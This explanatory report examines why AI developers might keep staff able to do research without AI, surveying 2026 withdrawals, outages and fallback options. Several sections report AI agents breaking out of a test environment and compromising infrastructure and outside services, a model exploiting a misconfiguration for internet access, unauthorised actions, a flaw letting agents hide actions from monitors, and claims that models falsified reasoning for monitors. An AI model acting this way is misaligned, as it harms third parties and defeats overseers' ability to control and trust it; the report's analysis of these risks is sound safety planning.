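# Keeping a human research capability in reserve in case AI assistance must be withdrawn

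## What a human research reserve is and why it is proposed

A human research reserve is a group of people whom an AI developer keeps prepared to do defined research work without AI, with the tools and records they need. The reason for keeping one is that by 2026 the companies building the most capable AI models had handed much of their own research to agents. Agents are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. They write code, launch and monitor training runs, and trace failures, mostly under human direction.

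A developer's managers might come to suspect that the model behind those agents has aims its makers did not intend, or that an intruder has altered it. They would then have to decide whether to switch it off. If they did, experiments would be left half finished and training jobs would keep running with nobody watching them. Someone would have to continue the essential work and find out what went wrong, in a codebase that the suspect model largely wrote, and they could not safely give that investigation to the model itself. Developers do face such decisions. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its report *Research acceleration* (2026).

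### The main terms

A withdrawal means that a developer stops using some or all AI models in its own research, either by choice or because it loses access. This differs from a pause in AI development, since a company can stop training its next model and keep using its AI agents for everything else.

A fallback model is an older, weaker or separately built AI model that researchers use in place of the withdrawn one. If the developer has good reason to trust the fallback, agents can continue much of the work, though more slowly, and the work relies only modestly on human skill. The human reserve matters when no trustworthy fallback is available, and for work that a developer would not want any AI model to do alone, such as investigating the suspect model.

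Unaided capacity is how much research an organisation can complete in a given time without AI assistance. It cannot be judged from the members' individual skills alone. Fifty people who could each write a training program from scratch may have little unaided capacity if none of them has read the code the company runs. Unaided capacity also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot fully write down. For example, experienced staff may know which alarm in a training run to ignore, or why a setting that looks wrong has to stay as it is.

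### How much research already runs through AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published measurements of how much their research depends on AI agents. Nearly all the figures are self-reported, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

In mid-August 2026, by OpenAI's count, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates this as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below total human labour. The count includes agents running in parallel and subagents, which other agents start. It measures only how long agents ran, and an agent can run for a long time and produce very little.

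The newest figures come from OpenAI's November sequel to that report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Infobae's Spanish-language account of the sequel, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, eleven times the May level. August's figure of 3.1 excludes weekends. On the same five-day basis, October's would be about 8, so the growth since August is probably larger than the two published figures suggest.

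Agents still fail often. OpenAI estimates that on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded on their own 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. Success also varies with the kind of work. Infobae reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model.

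Someone planning a reserve can use those percentages to judge how much of each task people still do. People have withdrawn furthest from monitoring training runs, so unaided practice is likely to be scarcest there, while engineers still get practice working on inference code. People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

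Two other observations from OpenAI's September report may matter more to a reserve than the running times. Posts have fallen on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests moved. Attendance also declined in 2026 at several teams' office hours, where researchers get help with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI reported only one.

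This helps with daily work because researchers get unstuck faster. But help channels are also where people who know the infrastructure pass tacit knowledge to those who don't. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee similarly observes that asking Claude for a small favour is faster than asking a colleague, but each such request is a lost chance for people to work together. The loss may be smaller than it looks if agents log what they did and staff keep and read the logs.

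As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. One employee reported having written no code for about five months.

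In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of who leads the company's AI research and development. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

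If AI assistance were withdrawn, a developer's loss would depend on the speed-up factor, g, which is output per researcher-hour with AI divided by output per researcher-hour without it. Staff estimates of g vary widely.

- In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was about 4 with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.
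- By autumn, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* takes this from an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which drew on informal polls and interviews.
- OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up, hypothetically, to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of headcount, as The Rundown AI reports. If output rises in proportion to headcount, and the alternative is no AI at all, that answer implies a g of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Respondents may have had older agents in mind as the alternative, in which case 1.7 is too low.

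METR's headline estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged AI assistance likely to explain most of the acceleration. This estimate cannot be used as g, because it measures the progress of a whole company, which computing power and human decisions also limit, and because the earlier period already included some AI help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard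 to say exactly how much".

Developers also have commercial reasons to make their models look productive. Anthropic published its June essay about a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the timing had drawn some suspicion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that more AI-written code points to a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". His doubt weakens forecasts of AI progress more than it weakens the case for a reserve. Even if Claude's true share of merged code were 60%, staff working without AI would have to start with code that none of them had written.

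Neither OpenAI's September report nor Anthropic's June essay measures what staff can do with their agents switched off. The poll answers come closest, but they are guesses by people who had the models available.

### Supervising AI and working without it

Developers have two reasons to keep human research skill. While AI does the research, people need to supervise it by setting goals, reading what agents produce, catching errors and deciding which results to trust. If AI is withdrawn, people need to do the research themselves. A human research reserve is meant for this second case, and a developer can have many supervisors without having a reserve.

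Everyday work now gives researchers and engineers practice in supervising AI. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, engineers mostly direct and review code rather than type it, and human review has become a bottleneck. This work doesn't require anyone to write a training program or find a fault without AI help.

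Anthropic describes an incident that shows how supervising AI work differs from doing the work unaided. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. To supervise, the engineer had to judge whether the diagnosis was sound. Without Claude, the engineer would have needed to know how the jobs start, which settings they read and how to test them safely, and the jobs would have kept crashing during the two or three days of work. An engineer who approves such fixes every week may still go a year without finding one alone.

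Unaided research and supervising AI require overlapping skills. Someone who has never traced a failed run is probably a poor judge of an agent's account of one, so unaided practice may well improve supervision too. Supervision is less certain to improve unaided research, because it has come to rely on AI itself. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they merge. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, it would lose the author of most of its new code and one of the reviewers at once. Some people may be losing their understanding of their own work even with the models available. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they had been doing.

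People investigating a suspect model would need both abilities. They would have to read a large volume of AI-written code critically, as supervisors do, without AI to search, summarise or test it.

### The case for a reserve and the case against it

A reserve is proposed because a developer will find it hard to withdraw a model if nobody can work without it. Managers who expect research to stop will want more proof before they withdraw the model, and they will be under pressure to restore it before anyone understands what it did. That pressure is likely to be strong. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, as Infobae reports. A cautious decision is easier when people can keep essential work going and investigate without relying on the suspect model. Such people also help a developer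 act on its public position. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but a developer that cannot function without its newest model will find some forms of that option very hard to use. A company cannot store skill the way it can keep an old model on disk. If its people have lost the ability to do the work, it will not be able to hire or retrain replacements in the week of an incident.

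However, a reserve reduces output every year and may never be needed. An hour of unaided work yields 1/g of what the same researcher would produce with AI, so it gives up three-quarters of the normal output if g is 4 and eleven-twelfths if g is 12. Each practice hour therefore gives up more output as the models improve, and competitors without a reserve avoid this loss. A fallback model might cover most withdrawals with a much smaller loss. A reserve could also protect only a small, chosen part of the research. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years, and no reserve of practical size could match that pace. A developer that never tests its reserve may withdraw a model believing that its staff can cope, and find out only after the agents are off that they cannot.

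## Which withdrawals to plan for

A developer has to decide which withdrawals its reserve should cover before it decides how large the reserve should be. The events of 2026 offer some guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own AI work that year over safety and security concerns, and in June the US government cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models without notice. For each event, a planner needs to know what triggered the stop, which models it covered, how long it lasted, how much warning staff had and what they could still use.

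The answers depend mostly on the cause, and withdrawals fall into three kinds:

- Suspected misalignment: staff have evidence that a model has aims its makers did not intend, or that it will not stay within the limits they set.
- Compromise: an intruder or an AI agent has tampered with the model or with the systems around it, such as the computing clusters it runs on.
- Lost access: the developer has no particular doubt about the model but cannot use it, because of an outage, a supplier's decision or a government order.

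A real event can combine these types of withdrawal. OpenAI's shutdown in July began with agents that broke their limits, and it left engineers unable to trust their own infrastructure.

### Pauses in training and pauses in assistance

A pause in training can leave researchers with all their AI agents, so only a pause in using models as research assistants tests a human research reserve. Several of the best-known pauses of 2026 were mainly pauses in training.

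OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. She described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

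Judging by the published numbers, OpenAI's researchers kept their agents throughout. The count of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday dates from mid-August, less than four weeks after the July shutdown. OpenAI also recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. More computing power explains some of that rise, but an organisation that had just lost its assistants would be unlikely to set such a record.

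Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It had also halted external cyber evaluations. Neither step would by itself stop Anthropic's staff from delegating work to Claude.

Training pauses are still useful to a planner as evidence that a developer under commercial pressure will stop expensive work, which makes a withdrawal of assistance more plausible. They also affect how much a reserve would have to do, because someone has to watch training runs and trace their failures. A developer that stops training and assistance together leaves its reserve with fewer urgent tasks than one that loses its agents while large runs continue.

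### Suspected misalignment

The clearest example is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), during initial limited, monitored use by staff, the model took unauthorised actions of kinds that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to keep to its instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before July 20.

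OpenAI did not publish when this pause began, but it probably lasted weeks rather than days, given how much work OpenAI did before restoring access. The model's use was limited from the start, so few people can have depended on it and researchers probably lost little time. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A developer should therefore expect the behaviour that triggers a withdrawal to appear during real work, when people may already rely on the model.

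Once staff suspect a model, they have to decide which related models to withdraw as well. Product names don't reliably show which models are related. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model with different safeguards, so evidence of unintended aims in one would count against the other. Staff would also have doubts about any model trained on the suspected model's outputs or with code it wrote. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a strict rule against using such models might leave the company with no recent model it could trust.

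A withdrawal may come with very little warning. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced after July, its systems are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The whole process can take about an hour, but it stops only one activity, such as a training run. Managers would presumably need longer to decide whether to withdraw a model from the whole research organisation.

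#### The August restrictions on Astra

A developer may get more warning when the trigger is a test result. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. OpenAI says a model at this level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The finding concerned what Astra could do, and OpenAI had no need to suspect its aims. The restrictions therefore don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, but for planning they belong next to suspected misalignment, because they applied to one family of models and left the others in use.

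Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had to run in more secure research environments, and OpenAI began monitoring all use of it with tools. On August 18, eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to those environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Meanwhile, researchers used much of the freed computing power for other models.

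Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. A developer schedules its own capability tests, so its managers can know weeks ahead that a result might force restrictions, and can use that time to move work away from the model. They would not have that time if an incident forced the withdrawal.

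#### The September pause

OpenAI's September pause came closest to a real test of working without AI. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

That pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the resumption until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which may be a misprint, since 11 days before October 1 is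 September 20. September 20 was a Sunday, so the pause lasted eight working days.

It is unclear how much assistance researchers lost in those eight days. OpenAI announced a pause on using its most capable models with tools, which would still have let researchers run weaker agents and question the strongest models in an ordinary chat. But reports of the restart refer to internal use in general, so the pause may have been wider. Either way, OpenAI kept using some AI. Before restarting, it had teams of agents attack its research environments to find weaknesses, which it then repaired.

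The three news reports cover security repairs but not how much research was completed during the pause, which tasks had to wait, or whether people went back to writing code themselves. OpenAI later reported high agent use for October, but the pause ended on October 1, so that figure does not show how staff worked during it. OpenAI may have better internal records, which would be the most useful evidence anyone has on what a leading developer's staff can do when they lose their best agents.

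A developer that withdraws a model on suspicion can normally still use its clusters, code repositories and records, along with any models it has reason to trust. Its main difficulty is deciding which models to trust.

### Compromise

OpenAI's July shutdown followed a break-in by its own agents. The agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services that OpenAI did not name. They had also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service that starts the isolated workspaces where code runs. It also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access.

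OpenAI says it restored a limited, more secure way of running code "fairly quickly", but gives no date. It then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Computing use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of the computing power in its Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments to test the security improvements, so ordinary training of that class was well below normal for about two and a half weeks, even though limited code execution came back sooner.

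The July shutdown mainly affected training and experiments, but the same cause could easily take away assistance. Staff who suspect one model can usually run another on the same systems, but if they can't trust the systems, they have nowhere safe to run any model, including the older one they had planned to fall back on. An attacker who controls a shared service may be able to read or alter whatever passes through it. Compromise is the cause of withdrawal most likely to leave researchers with no AI, unless the developer keeps a fallback model on separate systems.

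A narrower compromise would be easier to handle. If an intruder had altered only one model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), staff could restore an earlier copy once they knew when the intruder got in. None of the 2026 events described here involved an outsider altering a developer's model, so planners have no recent example of this case to work from.

#### How long a compromise might last

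It can be hard to determine when a compromise began. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff told a security conference on August 5 that the agents had worked together for months before the hack. If so, code and results from those months may also need checking, and the last state of the systems that anyone can fully trust is months old. A reserve would then have to verify its material as it worked.

Investigations also tend to widen. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every and does not work at OpenAI, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-running than they first thought. Later events fit his account. The Straits Times reported that by October 23 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

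In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Nobody reported that agents had used this weakness. If they had, investigators would have had incomplete logs, and reconstructing events from other records takes longer. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

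OpenAI's review of its models' activity was still under way on October 23, 95 days after the July shutdown, but OpenAI had restored most of its AI use long before then. A more cautious developer might keep its models off until the review finished, or a regulator might require it to. With a review as slow as OpenAI's, that developer would have to work without its models for more than three months. This is the best reason in the 2026 record to plan for a withdrawal longer than a few weeks, though no developer has yet chosen to wait that long.

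Compromise also comes with the least useful warning, because staff may discover the intrusion only after losing systems they need for the response. The developer may also lose AI models it relies on for defence. OpenAI expects AI models soon to drive most of its security work, including defence against other models. If it then had to switch those models off, people would have to take over security as well as research, probably in the same week.

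### Lost access

#### Outages

Outages are the most frequent interruptions to AI access and usually the shortest. On July 27, 2026, an outage affected the Claude website, the Claude Code programming tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude. Users filed more than 2,000 reports, and Anthropic restored service within an hour, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage*. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so the length of the outage is approximate.

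An earlier disruption on June 2 also affected developers who used Claude Code. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, advises managers to check how much their developers slow down during such an outage. It suggests that if their speed falls by half, this could be a sign of gaps in documentation and onboarding.

These accounts describe customers, but a developer that runs its own models may serve its researchers from separate systems. Those researchers could keep access during a public outage, or lose it because of an internal fault that doesn't appear on any public status page. In either case, staff can wait out an hour-long interruption. An outage matters more if it coincides with a failing training run that only agents have been watching.

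#### Suppliers' decisions

Suppliers can also end access for business reasons, and they will usually give notice. On August 28, after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare. This kind of cutoff has no planned end, but it applies to only one supplier's models, so the customer can switch to another supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed because they build the models they use. Smaller developers and research institutes that rent their agents have more reason to plan for this.

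#### Government orders

A government order caused the longest loss of AI assistance in 2026 for which dates were published. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, it received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening.

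The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. To stop the technique, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the duration of the controls at 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after 12 weekdays without it.

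The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. They may have been lucky in how the government wrote the order. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had worried the government. An order covering every model with that ability would have removed the obvious fallbacks too. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no special danger, but the point about fallbacks would hold even if its tests overstated the similarity.

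Orders may also affect more than one developer at a time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asked to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that relies on a rival's newest model as a backup could lose access to both that model and its own in the same month.

An export order could also divide a research team, with some researchers suddenly losing the newest model while their colleagues keep it. Greenberg Traurig warns that the rules may apply when foreign employees or contractors reach a controlled model indirectly, for example through an internal tool or an agent that forwards their requests automatically. A developer would therefore need to know which of its tools call which models. If most of the people who understand the training infrastructure are foreign nationals, the order could disrupt the work the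 company most needs to continue.

The suspension provides little evidence of how well researchers cope without AI. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it. Neither of Anthropic's statements describes how its own researchers worked during the weeks of the suspension.

### How long the 2026 events lasted

The table lists the events by kind, scope and duration. "Assistance" means that people could no longer use a model in their work.

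| Event | Kind | What stopped | Training or assistance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, before July 20 | Suspected misalignment | Limited internal use of one model | Assistance | Unpublished, probably weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | Lost access (government order) | Both models, for all customers | Assistance | 18 days until controls ended, 19 until Fable 5 returned |
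| OpenAI's container service, July 20 | Compromise | Training workspaces, plus frontier-model runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Mostly training | Unpublished; limited service returned "fairly quickly" |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, disclosed August 18 | Compromise and suspected misalignment | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Training | Two weeks; largest run on hold until August 28 |
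| Claude outage, July 27 | Lost access (outage) | Claude website, Claude Code and programming interface | Assistance | Under an hour |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, from August 7 | Precaution over capability | Astra work outside more secure environments | Both | At least 11 days for many workloads |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, disclosed August 31 | Safety precaution | Some reinforcement learning environments | Training | Several weeks |
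| OpenAI's most capable models, from September 20 | Suspected misalignment | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Both | 11 days |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, announced August 28 | Lost access (supplier's decision) | One supplier's models | Assistance | Proposed from November 12, no end date |

The durations probably understate the disruption, because access often came back in a reduced form. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards on its long-horizon model conservative, then had to tune them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. A planner should allow for slower work for a time after each withdrawal ends.

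No event in the table is known to have left a developer's researchers without any AI model for a full working day. The 18-day order covered only the newest models, and OpenAI's 11-day pause apparently did too. The July 27 outage affected many Claude models at once, but it ended within an hour, and customers could have turned to other suppliers. A complete withdrawal lasting a day, two weeks or three months is therefore untested, as is a loss of only the newest models for more than about three weeks.

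The length of a withdrawal matters because a reserve protects different things in short and long withdrawals. Suppose that AI normally speeds up work by a factor of g, and that all AI goes off for T working days. Staff who have kept their full unaided capacity would produce T/g days' worth of normal output, and staff who have lost it would produce almost nothing. A reserve can therefore save at most about T/g days of normal output. If g is 4, that is two days in an eight-day withdrawal and about 16 days in a 13-week withdrawal (65 working days). If g is 12, it is less than one day in the shorter withdrawal and about five and a half days in the longer one.

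Lost output is therefore a weak reason to keep a reserve for withdrawals of a week or two. In those weeks, a reserve is more valuable for keeping running jobs safe and investigating the suspect model or systems. In a withdrawal of several months, more work becomes too urgent to postpone, so the reserve also has to keep some research going.

A sensible plan would cover two cases. In the first, the newest models are unavailable for about three weeks while older ones still work, as happened in June. In the second, a compromise of shared systems removes every model at once, and an investigation keeps them off for up to three months. The second case is much less likely, and OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that a developer would restore some AI use well before three months had passed. It is still worth planning for because only people could continue the research during it, whereas a fallback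 model could do most of the research in the first case.

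## Choosing what to fall back on

A developer that withdraws a model can switch to an older model of its own, use another developer's model, have people do the work unaided, or stop the research until the model returns. It can also combine these, for instance by stopping most research while people investigate and an older model handles routine coding. A human research reserve is worth funding only for work that the other three options cover badly, so planners should compare all four before deciding what the reserve is for.

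An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback to adopt. Staff know how it behaves, their tools already work with it, and no supplier can take it away. However, it has a lot in common with the model it replaces, and it usually runs on the same clusters.

Researchers who distrust their own systems may still be able to use another developer's model, because it has its own weights and runs on someone else's computers. But they would have to send confidential code to a competitor and check that its terms let them use the model to build a rival one. The competitor could also end the service, as OpenAI proposed to do with Cursor. Buying access through a cloud company may help in an outage. OpenAI offers Astra through Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock as well as directly, according to The Dreamers' *GPT-6 Astra*. Cloud access wouldn't help if OpenAI or a government withdrew the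 model. Researchers could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Their code would stay in-house and no supplier could cut them off, but the model would probably be less capable.

People working unaided don't have to trust any model, but they produce only 1/g of normal output. For research that can wait, stopping therefore loses only a little more output than working unaided, and the difference shrinks as models improve. A developer can't stop everything, though, because someone still has to find out what went wrong.

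| Response | Suspected misalignment | Compromise | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same developer | Good if staff can rule out a shared fault | Poor unless a clean copy runs on separate systems | Good if only the newest models are lost |
| Another developer's model | Good for work the developer can share, though similar training may produce similar faults | Good if staff can reach it from clean machines | Good in an outage, weaker against an order covering several developers |
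| People working unaided | Slow, but independent of every model | Slow, and staff need clean tools and reliable records | Slow, and rarely worthwhile while any model works |
| Stopping the research | Safe for work that can wait, but leaves the investigation undone | Often necessary until some systems are clean | Cheap for an hour, expensive for months |

### The case for an older model

The most serious objection to a human reserve is that an older, trusted model will nearly always do better than unaided people. This is correct if only output matters. Suppose the newest model multiplies a researcher's output by g and the older one multiplies it by h. When the newest model is withdrawn, researchers who fall back on the older one keep h/g of their normal output, while unaided researchers keep 1/g. The older model therefore preserves more output whenever h is above 1, which means whenever it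 helps at all.

The advantage of falling back on an older model over working unaided is likely to grow, because the newest model today can serve as the fallback next year. Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made them about 4 times faster in March 2026 and around 12 times faster by autumn. If those guesses were right and researchers went back from the autumn model to the spring one, they would keep about a third of their normal output, compared with a twelfth if they worked unaided. The two figures come from different groups of staff, so the example only illustrates how large the gap could be.

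Older models can also do demanding work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, helped improve the software that OpenAI uses to run its models for customers, which cut serving costs by 20%, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. A developer that loses its best model can still get a lot of help from one at Sol's level.

Safety is another argument for falling back on weaker models. For safety work that people can't fully check, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends using models only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable models are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers. A schemer is a model that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. OpenAI found that monitors have a harder time detecting misbehaviour in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that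 fell back from Astra to Sol would get a weaker assistant that it could monitor more effectively.

How much a developer loses depends on how far back it has to go. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026, so going back seven months could halve what agents finish without help. A developer would lose far more by going back to a 2024 model, judging by OpenAI's internal poll.

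An older model that can be trusted is therefore a better fallback than a human reserve. The case for keeping the reserve depends on how often an event that discredits the newest model would also discredit the older one.

### When the older model is also in doubt

#### Shared training

Developers usually reuse training data, reward schemes and training environments when they build a new model, and they may train it partly on text that the old model wrote. If one of these caused the fault, the older model may have the same fault in a milder form.

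Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about catching and correcting misaligned models, gives some reason to worry that a fallback model may share the fault of the model it replaces. According to the essay, Anthropic has generally traced the misalignment it has seen to "contingent, understandable errors in our training strategies". A mistake in a reward scheme is easier to fix than a deep tendency of AI models, but it affects every model trained with that scheme, so staff would have to look up which models those were before clearing any of them. This is reasoning from how developers build models, and it doesn't establish how often faults pass from one generation to the next.

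The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that an older model can fall under suspicion alongside a newer one. OpenAI admitted that the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Sol's involvement doesn't prove that the two models shared a training fault. But if OpenAI had later withdrawn Astra for similar behaviour, its most obvious fallback, Sol, would already have been involved in such an incident.

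Falling back on another developer's model gives only partial protection, because both models may have the same fault. Companies train models in similar ways, by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and some models learn to get the reward by breaking rules. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* connects this problem to incidents involving both OpenAI's models and Claude. A rival's model is unlikely to have been trained in the same faulty environment, but it may have learned the same bad habit in a different one.

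#### Shared code and systems

An older model may itself have written code that is now in doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, improved OpenAI's serving software. Those changes were harmless, but if Sol came under suspicion, OpenAI would have to check the software before using it to run any other model, including Sol's replacement. The same problem arises if a new model comes under suspicion soon after changing the software that runs the older one.

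The older model could also be compromised by what it reads. Redwood discusses hijacks, in which malicious text takes over a model's behaviour, and warns that they might spread from one model to another. The suspect model could have planted such text in its notes and logs, and an older model used to search them would read it. Staff can reduce this risk by giving the older model small extracts and no ability to act on them, though it then saves them less time.

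#### Faults that went unnoticed

The longer a fault went unnoticed, the more models and code it may have affected. Developers haven't always monitored their models closely enough to know when a fault began. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If a developer ran an older model without monitoring it, the records needed to rule out a fault in that model may not exist.

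A model may also conceal what it is doing. Freedom Bunker's article, which summarises reporting by Axios, cites unnamed insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic who say that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written false accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. These claims are second-hand and outsiders can't check them. If they are true, clean reasoning logs are weaker evidence than they used to be that a model has done nothing wrong.

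A developer could respond by choosing a fallback model that predates the earliest point at which the fault could have started. This makes the fallback safer but less capable. It also requires the developer to have kept the old weights, and software that can still run them, on storage that later agents couldn't alter.

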